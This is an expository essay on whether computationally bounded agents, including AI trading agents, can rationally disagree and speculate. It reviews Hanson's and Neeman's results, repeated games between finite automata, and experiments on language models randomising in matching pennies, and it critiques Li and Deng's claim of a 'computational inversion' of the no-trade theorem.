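An agent that knows its partner disagrees may conclude that the partner has reasoned badly. *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson, 2003) examines what else the agent must then believe. A "Bayesian wannabe" tries to update correctly but makes errors because its computing power is limited. Its estimate is the exact posterior plus an error, which can vary from state to state. Hanson proved that, under certain conditions, two wannabes with a common prior can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, by a similar amount, about an average error.

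An earlier version, in Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, sets out the conditions:

- Each agent thinks its own errors average about zero on the occasions when the two knowingly disagree.
- At least one of them is "savvy", which means that its estimates of the two average errors are consistent with a simple inequality.
- The savvy agent thinks that both are usually right about when they are in such a disagreement.
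- The agents agree that all this is so, and both know the result that connects these conditions to a disagreement about average errors.

The first condition is reasonable for any agent that wants to be accurate. If it thinks its estimates are 0.1 too high on average, it should subtract 0.1 from them.

The inequality follows from Aumann's argument. Suppose that whenever the agents knowingly disagree, Agent 1 gives an event a probability of 0.7 and Agent 2 gives it 0.4. Their exactly calculated posteriors would have the same average, m, over those occasions. The agents' average errors are therefore 0.7 − m and 0.4 − m, which differ by 0.3 whatever m is. If Agent 1 thinks its own average error is zero, it must think Agent 2's is −0.3. But Agent 2 thinks its own is zero, so they disagree by 0.3 about Agent 2's average error.

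The argument allows for some mistakes about when the two disagree. If the gap is at least ε, and each agent is right in a fraction p of the cases in which it thinks they knowingly disagree, the average errors differ by at least

pε − 2(1 − p).

With a gap of 0.3, this is about 0.28 if p is 0.99, but only 0.07 if p is 0.9. If p is below about 0.87, the inequality gives no information.

An average error depends on the prior and the agents' methods but is the same in every state, so private information is in principle irrelevant to it. Hanson therefore concludes that disagreements between such agents are fundamentally about priors or computation. In one of his examples, two agents agree on a gold coin's dimensions and the price of gold but value the coin differently because they use different approximations of π.

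To defend its disagreement with a short-thinking copy of the same model, a long-thinking copy has to claim that the other copy's errors point in a particular direction when they disagree, and that the other copy fails to correct for this. Having seen more or making smaller errors is not enough. The claim may be true, but both copies can make it. If their estimates are 0.7 and 0.4, at least one of them must have an average error of 0.15 or more. If they bet at 0.55, each expects to gain 0.15, and at most one of them can be right.

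Smaller errors do justify giving the other copy's estimate less weight. *A Model Disagreement* studies this problem using two agents who know that they make mistakes and who take turns reporting their estimates of a sum as they learn its terms. As a simpler example, suppose the long-thinking copy says 0.7 and the short-thinking copy says 0.4. Both are estimating the same exact posterior, their errors average zero, and the short-thinking copy's errors are typically twice as large. If the errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the long-thinking copy's estimate a weight of 4/5, so both should move to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. But copies of one model probably make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the short-thinking copy's estimate should get no weight, and both should say 0.7. In both cases, if the copies agree about the sizes and correlation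 of their errors, they should reach the same estimate and have no reason to bet against each other.

Hanson's theorem doesn't show that the disagreement will end, and he left open whether it can be rational to disagree about computation. His description of average error as a matter on which the agents have no relevant information is also hard to apply. He acknowledges that calculating the average error exactly would be extremely difficult, since this requires the posteriors that the agents could not calculate. In practice, they would look at how their past disagreements turned out, which is information in the ordinary sense. If a state also includes the results of computations, as it does for Halpern and Pass, the average error can vary between states, and Hanson's distinction between information and computation largely disappears.

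The theorem is more convincing as a test of an agent's reasons for continuing to disagree. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) suggests that many human disagreements arise because people have prior beliefs that they reason better than others. Two copies of one model might each have learned the belief "I reason better than others". Since "I" would refer to a different copy in each case, they could disagree despite having identical weights.

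### Slight doubts about the other side

Neeman also asked how much trade is possible if traders are almost certain that everyone is rational. His model sets no limit on computing power, but gives each trader a small probability of choosing a bad action. He compares this to a trader who occasionally arrives late, leaving a junior colleague to buy an asset that the trader would have sold. An AI agent that runs out of time and leaves an old order in place would have the same effect.

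A small example shows how these doubts can lead to trade.

| State | Probability | A receives from B | Who makes a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.98 | 0 | nobody |
| B's error | 0.01 | +100 | B accepts although it knows that it will lose |
| A's error | 0.01 | −100 | A accepts although it knows that it will lose |

A cannot distinguish the normal state from B's error, and B cannot distinguish it from A's error. In the normal state, neither has made an error, but each expects to gain 100 × 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01, because the other might have made one. Both are about 99% sure that the state is normal, and hence that both are rational and want the bet. They are also about 99% sure that the other is this sure, and so on without end.

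Neeman proved that this is possible no matter how small the chance of error is or how close the shared confidence is to 100%, as long as that confidence is below 100% and the traders' partitions overlap in a suitable way. Risk-neutral traders would accept such a bet at any size, because multiplying the payoffs in the example by 1,000 would also multiply both expected gains by 1,000. Risk-averse traders limit the size of their bets, but will still trade if they are tolerant enough of risk.

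The traders still disagree only slightly. If their posteriors are almost common knowledge in this sense, with confidence p at every level, the posteriors can differ by at most 1 − p. In the example, A assigns B's error a probability of about 1%, and B assigns it zero. Their expected gains add up to 2.02 on a bet whose best and worst outcomes are 200 apart. A fee of slightly more than 1% of that range would therefore prevent the trade, however large the bet. Neeman's theorem explains how rational agents could make very large speculative trades, but it doesn't explain why they would pay much to make them.

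The traders don't profit in the long run either. A loses as much through its own errors as it wins from B's, so its average gain over all three states is zero. If trading carries any fee, both would do better by committing in advance never to trade. Without that commitment, the bet is still attractive in the normal state, because each knows that it is not making an error this time. Neeman acknowledges that it is somewhat awkward for traders to expect their own irrationality, and notes that with different priors, each could believe that only others make mistakes.

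### Possibilities that an agent does not consider

The errors so far concern states the agent could have considered. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish three ways to be unaware of something. An agent may not be attending to it, may lack the concepts to think about it, or may be unable to process it, for example because that would take too much time or memory.

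Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, found that when agents are aware of different things, a common prior no longer rules out speculative trade in every state, but it still rules out common certainty that both strictly prefer to trade. Common certainty of a claim means that both agents give it probability 1, both give probability 1 to that fact, and so on. They also proved a version of the agreement theorem. Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, extended the no-trade result to infinitely many states.

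An example from Fritz and Lederman seems to show greater damage. An asset pays 1, 5, 7, 5 or 1 in five equally likely states. Alice knows which state she is in when it is 2, 3 or 4. In state 1, she thinks that 1, 2 and 3 are all possible, and in state 5, she thinks that 3, 4 and 5 are. She values the asset at 13/3, or about 4.33, in states 1 and 5, and at 5 or 7 in the others. Bob has no information and values it at 3.80. At a price of 4, Alice always wants to buy and Bob always wants to sell, so they trade in every state and Alice loses 0.20 on average.

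But it is not clear that unawareness causes this trade. In state 1, Alice could rule out states 2 and 3, because she would have recognised either one. She doesn't, and so makes the same mistake as the agent that ignores timeouts. Her sets {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} also overlap in the same way. The example shows that trade is compatible with the rules that Fritz and Lederman impose on unawareness, as they intended, but it gives little reason to think that unawareness leads to trade if agents otherwise reason well.

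These models are also poorly suited to the kind of unawareness that a small compute budget produces. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argue that ordinary models built from states cannot represent unawareness at all. Fritz and Lederman defend the models for cases of inattention and missing concepts, but concede that their defence may not cover an inability to process something, which depends on a sentence's wording as well as its meaning. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, since a model built from states treats two logically equivalent sentences as one event.

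## Repeated bets between a small and a large automaton

Even an agent that draws every inference correctly can lose money if its opponent can predict its next move. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied this risk with models in which two players of unequal computing power repeatedly play the same simple game. These models limit the complexity of the players' strategies, which in practice means their memory, but mostly leave computing time unlimited.

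### Matching pennies with machines

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and its current state and the opponent's move determine its next state. The complexity of a strategy is the number of states in the smallest automaton that can play it. "Always play heads" takes one state. "Play heads until the opponent plays tails, then play tails forever" takes two. Repeating a string of 1,000 random moves usually takes 1,000 states, one for each place in the string.

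Suppose two players use automata to play matching pennies forever, for $1 a round. The small player has k states and wins when the coins differ, while the large player has m states and wins when they match. Each player may choose its automaton at random before the first round, but the automaton then follows fixed rules. The two automata have at most k × m combinations of states, so their play eventually repeats, and each player has a well-defined average payoff.

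In a single round, either player can guarantee an average payoff of 0, the *value* of the game, by showing heads with probability 1/2. Without randomising, the small player can guarantee only −1, its pure security level, because an opponent who knew its move would always match it. In the repeated game, the small player's average payoff lies between −1 and 0 if both sides play as well as they can.

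### Why a random string protects the small player

Ben-Porath (1991) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that the small player's average payoff tends to 0 as both automata grow, provided that (log m)/k and (log k)/m tend to 0. Even if the large player has k¹⁰⁰ states, its advantage vanishes in the limit. Under the same conditions, the average payoff in any zero-sum game tends to the value of a single round.

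The small player protects itself by tossing k coins before the game and playing the results in a loop. To exploit the repetition, the large player has to remember the string, and an automaton with a million states can carry only about 20 bits from one round to the next.

The game theorist Abraham Neyman (1997), in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a short version of the proof:

1. Take any automaton the large player might use. Whenever the string starts again, this automaton is in one of its m states.
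2. Suppose it starts in one particular state. Its guess about each coin then depends only on that state and the coins it has seen since, so each guess has an even chance of being right. The chance that it guesses more than 60% of the k coins correctly is at most e^(−0.02k).
3. The state in which it starts a later pass may depend on the string, so the proof has to cover all of them. The chance that *any* of the m states would lead to such a good pass is at most m × e^(−0.02k).
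4. If none of them would, the large player can't win more than 60% of the rounds in any pass, however often the string repeats.

With k = 1,000 and m = k² = 1 million, the chance in step 3 is about 0.2%. With k = 100,000 and m = k² = 10 billion, the same calculation gives a limit of about 51.2% instead of 60%.

### How large the large player must be

With exponentially many states, the large player can win almost every round. Ben-Porath lists all the automata that the small player could be using. The large player starts with the moves that would beat the first automaton on the list. When it loses a round, it moves on to the next automaton, and once it reaches the right one it never loses again. If the small player has ten states, the large player needs about 10²⁵ states to do this.

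Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studied the same game under another name and reduced this number to 2ᵏ times a polynomial in k. For ten states, the construction needs fewer than a billion. The number is smaller because a player who keeps winning needs to know only how the small automaton moves while it is losing. That behaviour is a single string of moves that runs into a loop, and there are far fewer such strings than automata. But after a wrong guess, the large player no longer knows which state the small automaton is in. Makarov therefore repeats every guess many times in random order, and shows that at least one such order beats every small automaton.

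No single automaton can do this with many fewer than 2ᵏ states. The small player's losing moves can form about 2ᵏ/k essentially different loops of length k. To win forever against all of them, the large player needs a separate loop of at least k states for each.

A large player that chooses its automaton at random and tolerates a few losses needs slightly fewer states. Neyman and Spencer showed in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008) that the small player's average is already close to −1 when m is about 1.999ᵏ, and tends to −1 once m reaches roughly 2ᵏ. In games with more than two moves, a result that holds for all payoffs requires replacing the 2 with the smaller of the two players' numbers of moves.

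The large player also guesses the small player's next moves and checks whether the guess was right. If a guess is right for k rounds in a row, the small automaton must have returned to an earlier state, so the large player can loop back and keep winning. But a guess that is right in 95% of rounds is nearly as profitable, and such guesses are much easier to find. For 100 coin flips, about 79 million guesses are wrong in at most five places, and only one of them is exactly right.

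### From states to memory

The required advantage is astronomical in states but much smaller in bits of memory, because a machine with b bits has 2ᵇ states. A player with 40 bits has k = 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. An opponent with 2ᵏ states needs k bits, or 137 gigabytes, which a single server can hold.

What an opponent with less memory can achieve is an open problem in general. For a small player that ignores its opponent's moves, as the looped string does, Neyman (2006), in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, gives an exact answer in the limit of large k. In matching pennies, the large player wins a fraction w of the rounds, where

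1 + w log₂ w + (1 − w) log₂(1 − w) = (log₂ m)/k.

The left side is the number of bits needed per round to predict a fair coin with accuracy w. The right side is the large player's memory, in bits, divided by the length of the string. For a small player with 40 bits, this gives:

| Large player's memory | Rounds it wins | Small player's average loss per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 kilobytes | 50.01% | $0.0002 |
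| 1 megabyte | 50.2% | $0.003 |
| 1.4 gigabytes | 56% | $0.12 |
| 14 gigabytes | 68% | $0.37 |
| 69 gigabytes | 89% | $0.78 |
| 137 gigabytes | almost 100% | almost $1 |

With five kilobytes of memory, the large player has k¹⁰⁰⁰ states, which wins it about one extra round in 10,000. A small player that also reacts to its opponent can do at least as well as the table shows, because it can always ignore the opponent.

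However, the number of states measures only the memory that changes during play. The small player must also store its trillion coin tosses. In the automaton model, they are part of the fixed rule that assigns a move to each state, and the model does not count the size of that rule. The small player therefore has 40 bits of working memory plus a read-only table of 137 gigabytes, and the large player needs about enough working memory to copy the table. This makes the threshold much less surprising, and we can infer little from it about an agent that is small in every respect.

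Ben-Porath also points out that the theory limits how complicated a strategy can be to carry out, but not how hard it can be to choose. He suggests thinking of players with unlimited abilities who must act through limited devices. This fits a company that designs a simple trading bot better than it fits a weak model that has to devise its own strategy.

The results also concern games that never end. During the first pass through the string, its coins are as unpredictable as fresh tosses, so no opponent can gain anything. At a million rounds per second, the first pass through 2⁴⁰ coins would take about 13 days. According to Neyman, even an opponent with unlimited states is known to predict a k-state player reliably only when the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds. He conjectures that reliable prediction isn't possible much sooner.

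### Fresh coins and short seeds

An agent that can toss a new coin in every round doesn't need a string. With a single state, it can show heads with probability 1/2 each time, which guarantees an average of 0 against any opponent. Neyman calls the zero-sum theory "trivial" if automata may randomise during play.

Language models have trouble with this simple defence. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had models play a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, and found that they used nearly fixed strategies. Reasoning did not solve the problem. When the models could see their past choices, they alternated, filled quotas or kept repeating a choice instead of choosing independently each time. With a random number generator, every model could follow prescribed probabilities closely. But some stopped using the generator as their prize rose, although in equilibrium a player's own prize should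 not affect the probabilities it uses.

Describing almost the same game differently can also change how models play. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), a new description led them to speculate about what the other player would think instead of looking for the equilibrium. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that prompting could make stronger models randomise more, while weaker ones tended to play deterministically whatever the prompt, so the agents that most need to randomise may be the least likely to do so.

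An agent with few random bits can stretch them over more rounds, but how well this works depends on its opponent's computing *time*. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, consider a player with 900 coin tosses for a game of 1,000 rounds. An opponent with unlimited time can list every sequence of moves that the tosses could produce. In each round, it discards the sequences that no longer fit and bets on the move that comes next in most of the remaining ones. They prove that the opponent gains at least $0.10 per round on average. If the player had only 256 tosses for a million rounds, the opponent would win almost every round.

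An opponent limited to polynomial time can't make such a list. Against such an opponent, a player can use its few random bits as the seed of a pseudorandom generator. Budinich and Fortnow show that short seeds are enough for an approximate equilibrium if and only if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that if they don't exist, a polynomial-time opponent can gain a noticeable advantage, but it leaves open how large this advantage can be.

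In practice, a cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed would protect a weak agent from any opponent that cannot break the generator. The seed takes 32 bytes and the program is short. The 40-bit player could use a generator too, but a fast opponent could try all 2⁴⁰ of its seeds.

A modest advantage is valuable if players may not randomise at all, even before the game, and each must commit to a repeating sequence. *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) showed that a player can guarantee almost the value of a single round if its sequence may be twice as long as its opponent's. This setting is close to Li and Deng's model.

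### When being predictable pays

Ben-Porath's small player knows its opponent's size, but choosing a bigger automaton would not protect it against an unlimited opponent. Gilboa and Samet (1989) proved in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* that in any repeated zero-sum game, a player without computing limits has a strategy that holds every finite automaton to its pure security level in the long run. In matching pennies, the unlimited player wins almost every round with this strategy.

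The opponent can do this with much less than unlimited power. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes a polynomial-time strategy for matching pennies that beats any finite automaton within a number of rounds polynomial in its number of states. The strategy gathers just enough information about the automaton to find a winning loop, and works without being given the automaton's size in advance. It doesn't threaten the agent with a 256-bit seed, because that agent's generator can have 2²⁵⁶ states, and a polynomial in that number is far too many rounds to play.

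In games that are not zero-sum, the weaker player can benefit from being rigid. Gilboa and Samet consider automata that can get from any state to any other, so the opponent can always undo the effects of an earlier move. The unlimited player has a strategy that is optimal against every such automaton. The weaker player can exploit this by choosing an automaton against which the best response is generous, which Gilboa and Samet call blackmail.

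The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a simple example. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose the weaker player uses this automaton:

| State | Its move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | defect | 1 | 2 |
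| 3 | defect | 2 | 3 |

If the opponent always cooperates, the automaton alternates between states 1 and 2, and the opponent averages 1.5 per round while the automaton averages 3.5. If the opponent always defects, it eventually earns 1 per round. If it defects only in state 1, it earns 4 and then has to cooperate twice, earning 0 each time, for an average of 1.33. The opponent's best response is therefore to always cooperate, and the three-state automaton earns more than twice as much as its unlimited opponent.

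Learning how to respond can also take much longer in such games. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until the opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, and then rewards the opponent. With n states, the sequence can be n − 1 moves long, and finding it can take exponentially many rounds. An automaton can't withhold rewards this way in matching pennies, because its opponent can win $1 in every round whichever coin the automaton shows.

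A seller could use the same kind of rigidity. If an object is worth 101 to a buyer and 99 to its owner, and the owner's program accepts nothing below 100.99, a buyer who learns this and adapts will pay that price, giving the owner almost all the gains from trade. But the buyer could also use a rigid program that never pays more than 99.01, and then they would not trade. Purely speculative trade produces no joint gains, so this kind of rigidity earns nothing there.

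### Adding the right to refuse

In matching pennies, the small player has to bet in every round. If either player may refuse a bet, the earlier argument from the right to refuse applies, because an automaton needs only one state to refuse every bet. The small player's pure security level rises from −1 to 0, and the value of the repeated game is 0 even if m is far above 2ᵏ and the large player can predict every move.

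The small player gives something up by refusing to bet if it has another reason to trade. If taking part is worth $0.10 a round to the 40-bit player, perhaps because its bets offset a risk elsewhere, it will keep playing the looped string as long as its opponent wins no more than 55% of the rounds. An opponent with about 1 gigabyte of memory could reach that level, by Neyman's formula. A larger opponent would drive the small player away unless it deliberately won less often than it could. The small player's predictability therefore reduces the gains from trade and can eliminate them, much as adverse selection can.

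Both players in these games know what every outcome pays, so the automata can learn only about each other's moves. In most trades, however, the players are uncertain about the asset, and even a slight advantage in computing power can matter. Gavrilovich and Kreps, in *Games with Incomplete Information on the Both Sides and with Public Signal*, construct games in which both automata receive the same public signal but only the larger one can decode it.

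In a small version of their simplest example, a contract pays 1 if a public string contains 6 ones and 0 if it contains 12. An automaton that reads a long string of ones must eventually go around a loop of its states. With three states, the loop has length 1, 2 or 3. All of these divide 6, so the automaton ends in the same state after 6 ones as after 12. An automaton with four states can use a loop of length 4. It ends halfway around the loop after 6 ones and back at the start after 12, so its final state shows what the contract pays.

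One extra state gives a player as much advantage here as a private signal would, although even k¹⁰⁰ states give almost no advantage in the limit for predicting an opponent's moves. Gavrilovich and Kreps assume that each player knows the size of the other's automaton. The three-state player therefore knows that its opponent can read the signal, so it should not bet on the contract if it is allowed to refuse.

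## Li and Deng's model, where equal computing power can prevent equilibrium

In the games between automata, a player is in danger when its opponent has much more computing power. In *Will AI Trade?*, Hanyu Li and Xiaotie Deng of Peking University claim that equal computing power can also cause problems, because AI agents with the same beliefs may trade if their power is exactly equal but will not if it differs slightly. They call this a "computational inversion" of the no-trade theorem. Their theorems establish when a certain kind of game has a Nash equilibrium, but their argument that this result applies to trade is much less convincing.

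### Endless loops

Each agent chooses an endless sequence of moves before play begins and follows it whatever the other agent does. From some point on, the sequence has to repeat the same block of moves forever. Li and Deng measure computing power by the length of this block, called the period. The model therefore limits the complexity of an agent's strategy but not the time it takes to choose one. An agent's payoff is its average over the infinite game, so what it earns before the repetition begins doesn't affect the payoff.

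An agent with period 6 must repeat a block of six moves. The block can be six heads, or HT three times, but the agent can't use a loop of four or five moves. Li and Deng compare this rule to an arms race in which everyone has to use all their power. Both agents know the payoffs, and neither has private information.

Li and Deng study very powerful agents, so they let both periods grow without limit. They consider how much either agent could gain by switching to a different sequence with the same period. The agents count as reaching a Nash equilibrium if they can choose sequences for which this gain shrinks to zero as the periods grow.

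The main result, Theorem 3.5, concerns agents with "almost identical" power, meaning the difference between their periods becomes negligible relative to the periods. Periods of n and n + 1 qualify, while n and 2n do not. Two such agents can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if their periods always differ from some point on. If the periods keep coinciding, however rarely, some game has no equilibrium.

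This problem arises in games such as matching pennies, where a player needs to be unpredictable. Many other games don't have it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can defect forever, which is an equilibrium whatever the periods are.

### HT against HTT

In Li and Deng's version of matching pennies, the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Agent 1 wins if the coins match. Suppose Agent 1 has period 2 and repeats HT, while Agent 2 has period 3 and repeats HTT. After six rounds, both are back at the start of their loops.

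| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 shows | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Agent 2 shows | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| Winner | Agent 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 2 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |

Each agent wins half the rounds. Agent 2 shows tails two-thirds of the time, so Agent 1 could win 2/3 of the rounds by repeating TT, a gain of 1/6. Agent 2 can't gain by switching, because Agent 1 shows heads and tails equally often and any loop of three moves would win Agent 2 half the rounds.

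Showing each face equally often protects Agent 1 only because each position in its loop coincides with each position in Agent 2's loop exactly once over the six rounds. This happens whenever the periods are coprime, meaning that they have no common factor above 1. The same pair of positions can then recur only after a multiple of both periods, and the smallest such multiple is their product. The product is also the number of possible pairs, so each pair occurs exactly once in that many rounds. At every point in its loop, an agent therefore faces the other's moves in the same proportions, as if the other were choosing at random with those probabilities.

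Longer loops can imitate a mixed strategy more closely. If the agents have periods n and n + 1, the agent with the even period can show heads exactly half the time. The other agent, with an odd period m, has to show one face at least (m + 1)/2 times per loop, which lets its opponent gain 1/(2m). For periods of 1,000 and 1,001, the possible gain is 1/2,002, or about 0.0005. Li and Deng also prove that agents with slightly different periods can approximate any equilibrium of the original one-round game in this way, including its payoffs.

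If the periods are equal, each position in one loop always meets the same position in the other. Either agent could therefore switch to a loop of the same length that beats the other's loop in every round. Since their payoffs add up to 1, one of them is getting at most 1/2 and would gain at least 1/2 by switching, however long the period is.

### The common factor

Periods of 1,000 and 1,002 are not coprime. Both are even, so odd-numbered positions in one loop meet only odd-numbered positions in the other. If both agents alternated heads and tails, each would show heads half the time, but either could predict the other perfectly.

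Li and Deng solve this problem by having the agents play in bundles of identical moves, each as long as the greatest common divisor of the two periods. With periods of 4 and 6, each bundle has two moves. HHTT against HHTTTT is the earlier example with each move doubled, so the possible gain is again 1/6. If the agents instead played HTHT against HTHTHT, Agent 1 would win every round, but Agent 2 could win every round by starting with tails.

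The proportions an agent wants may not fit whole bundles, so a few bundles will contain more than one kind of move. This does little harm if the agent has many bundles. The number of bundles, which is the agent's period divided by the greatest common divisor of the two agents' periods, limits how finely the agent can mix. This leads to Theorem B.3, a more general result that does not assume similar power. Two agents can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if the greatest common divisor of their periods becomes negligible relative to *both* periods.

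Theorem 3.5 follows because any common divisor of two different numbers also divides their difference, and so can't be larger than it. If the periods differ by only a small proportion, their greatest common divisor must be small relative to them.

Although Li and Deng don't calculate it, their bundling argument also shows how much instability remains in matching pennies at any particular periods. Take all the rounds whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by the greatest common divisor. Within this group of rounds, the two loops mix completely. Suppose Agent 1 shows heads in a fraction p of the group and Agent 2 in a fraction q. Agent 1 could win a fraction max(q, 1 − q) by always matching Agent 2's more common face, and Agent 2 could win max(p, 1 − p) by always showing the opposite of Agent 1's. At present, their winnings add up to 1, so their possible gains add up to

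max(p, 1 − p) + max(q, 1 − q) − 1.

An agent can bring its own term down to 1/2 if it has an even number of bundles, but only to 1/2 + 1/(2m) if it has an odd number, m.

| Periods | Greatest common divisor | Bundles | Smallest possible total of the two gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 and 1,001 | 1 | 1,000 and 1,001 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 and 1,500 | 500 | 2 and 3 | 0.17 |
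| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 and 2,001 | 1 | 1,000 and 2,001 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 and 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 and 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 and 1,000,001 | 1 | 1,000 and 1,000,001 | 0.0000005 |

One of the agents must have at least half of each total. With periods of n and 2n, the total is at least 1/2 however large n is, so one agent can always gain at least 1/4.

The exact minimum for n and 2n is a little higher, at 1/3. Agent 1, with the shorter loop, makes the same move in every round of a group. If Agent 2 shows both faces in that group, each agent wins half the rounds, and only Agent 2 can gain by switching. Agent 2's possible gain falls only if it wins some groups outright, and Agent 1 has a lot to gain in those groups. If Agent 2 wins a fraction x of the groups outright and splits the rest, Agent 1's possible gain is x and Agent 2's is (1 − x)/2. The two are equal when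 x is 1/3.

The claim that equality prevents equilibrium therefore depends on considering only nearly equal agents. An agent with a period of 1,000 can lack an equilibrium with an opponent a thousand times as powerful, and adding one move to the opponent's loop restores it. For two large periods picked at random, the greatest common divisor has only about a 6% chance of exceeding 10, so most unequal pairs could come close to an equilibrium. But it is hard to think of a real computing resource for which 2,001 units would behave so differently from 2,000.

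### Permission to use less power

Li and Deng then drop the rule that agents must use all their computing power, and let each choose any period up to its maximum. Theorem 4.4 shows that matching pennies has no equilibrium under this change, whatever the maximum periods are. For any pair of loops, at least one agent can gain 1/3 or more.

The proof has two steps. Suppose Agent 1's loop is at least as long as Agent 2's and Agent 1 wins a fraction u of the rounds.

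1. Agent 1 can switch to a loop as short as Agent 2's and win every round, which gains it 1 − u.
2. Agent 2 can swap heads and tails throughout its own loop. It then wins every round it used to lose, so its winnings rise from 1 − u to u, a gain of 2u − 1.

Agent 1's gain is above 1/3 if u is below 2/3, and Agent 2's gain is above 1/3 if u is above 2/3. If u is exactly 2/3, both gains are 1/3.

No figure larger than 1/3 would hold in general. Suppose Agent 2 now has the longer loop, of up to three moves, while Agent 1 can only repeat a single move. If Agent 1 always shows heads and Agent 2 repeats HTT, Agent 1 wins 1/3 of the rounds and Agent 2 wins 2/3. Agent 1 could win 2/3 by switching to tails, and Agent 2 could win every round by changing its own strategy instead.

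In Li and Deng's proof, agent 1 gains by copying the length of a loop that it can predict perfectly. This suggests that equilibrium fails because the agents are too predictable. Li and Deng instead attribute the failure to uncertainty, because an agent can no longer infer its opponent's behaviour from its opponent's maximum power.

Theorem 4.4 also undermines the contrast between equal and unequal agents. With periods of 1,000 and 1,001, an equilibrium exists only because the stronger agent is not allowed to use a loop of 1,000. This restriction is strange given how Li and Deng justify loops. They note that a machine with N internal states must return to an earlier state within N steps and then repeat itself, which gives a period of *at most* N. The flexible version of the model therefore fits their justification better, and in that version neither equal nor unequal agents have an equilibrium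 in matching pennies.

### Does a missing equilibrium mean trade?

The classic theorems conclude that in games with private information, rational agents with a common prior do not trade in equilibrium. One can rewrite any such game as a larger game without private information, in which a strategy is a plan for every piece of information the agent might receive. Li and Deng therefore treat a Nash equilibrium as a "no-trade" outcome. If there is no equilibrium, they expect the agents to keep adjusting their strategies, and they interpret this adjustment as trade.

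This reading faces several objections that the paper does not address. In matching pennies, the agents bet in every round whether or not they are in equilibrium, so HT against HTT involves as much betting as a pair of loops with equal periods. Yet only the equal-period pair would count as trade. The adjustment is also not part of the model, since each agent chooses its sequence once and keeps it forever. The theorems show that, for any pair of loops, at least one agent could have done better with a different loop.

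Equilibrium can also involve trade in every round. Suppose the earlier buyer and seller, who value an object at 101 and 99, can trade one for 100 in each round if both accept. Accepting forever is an equilibrium whatever their periods are, because either would forgo a gain of 1 in each round they refused.

Unlike the setting of the no-trade theorem, Li and Deng's model has no asset, no private information and no way to refuse. An asset and private information would take some work to add, but refusal can be added easily by giving each agent a third move, "refuse", and letting both get 1/2 in any round in which either one refuses, so that nobody wins or loses. The earlier argument from the right to refuse then applies to loops. An agent can refuse forever with a loop of any length, and the other agent then gets 1/2 whatever it plays. Both refusing forever is therefore an equilibrium whether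 or not their periods are equal, and it remains one if the agents may use less than their full power.

Equal periods now make betting harder to sustain. Consider one position in two loops of equal length:

- If both agents bet there, the loser would do better to show the other face.
- If only one agent bets there, the other would do better to stop refusing and show the winning face.
- If both refuse, neither can gain by changing its move.

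In an exact equilibrium, agents with equal periods must therefore refuse in every round. Agents with periods of 1,000 and 1,001 could also bet in every round and show heads about half the time, since neither could gain more than 0.0005 by changing strategy. So when agents can refuse, betting in every round can be close to an equilibrium for slightly unequal agents but not for equal ones, which is the reverse of Li and Deng's conclusion.

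Li and Deng warn that an arms race between slightly unequal agents could lead to a "silence of the market", and suggest that designers could encourage trade by letting agents use less than their full power. This advice seems unjustified. The example of the buyer and seller shows that an equilibrium need not prevent a trade that benefits both sides, and if a trade is purely speculative, the two agents lose nothing on average by not making it.

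### Secret choices

The results also depend on ruling out random choices. Suppose that, before play begins, each agent secretly tosses a coin and then shows that face forever. Its opponent must commit to a sequence without seeing the toss, so it wins each round with probability 1/2 whatever it does. This is an exact equilibrium of matching pennies for any periods, and it remains one if agents may use less power. The same method works in every finite two-player game if each agent draws one move using the probabilities from an equilibrium of the one-round game and repeats it forever.

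One coin toss is enough only because the agents can't react to each other. A player needs a long random string against an opponent that observes its moves. This is the case in Ben-Porath's model, where players who choose their automata at random do about as well as in a single round, even if the automata are equally large.

Li and Deng acknowledge that their results would have to change if agents could randomise. But they argue that AI agents usually use pseudo-randomness from a fixed seed, which makes their behaviour deterministic, and that any difference becomes negligible in the long run.

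But an agent can follow a deterministic rule and still be unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know its seed. Choosing a secret seed is a random choice among sequences. *Algorithmic Rationality* mentions a related idea of Aumann's, in which each player's move is already settled and the probabilities in a mixed strategy describe the other players' beliefs about that move, so no player has to randomize. The reply is stronger if the opponent knows the seed, as it might if two copies of a model ran with the same default settings.

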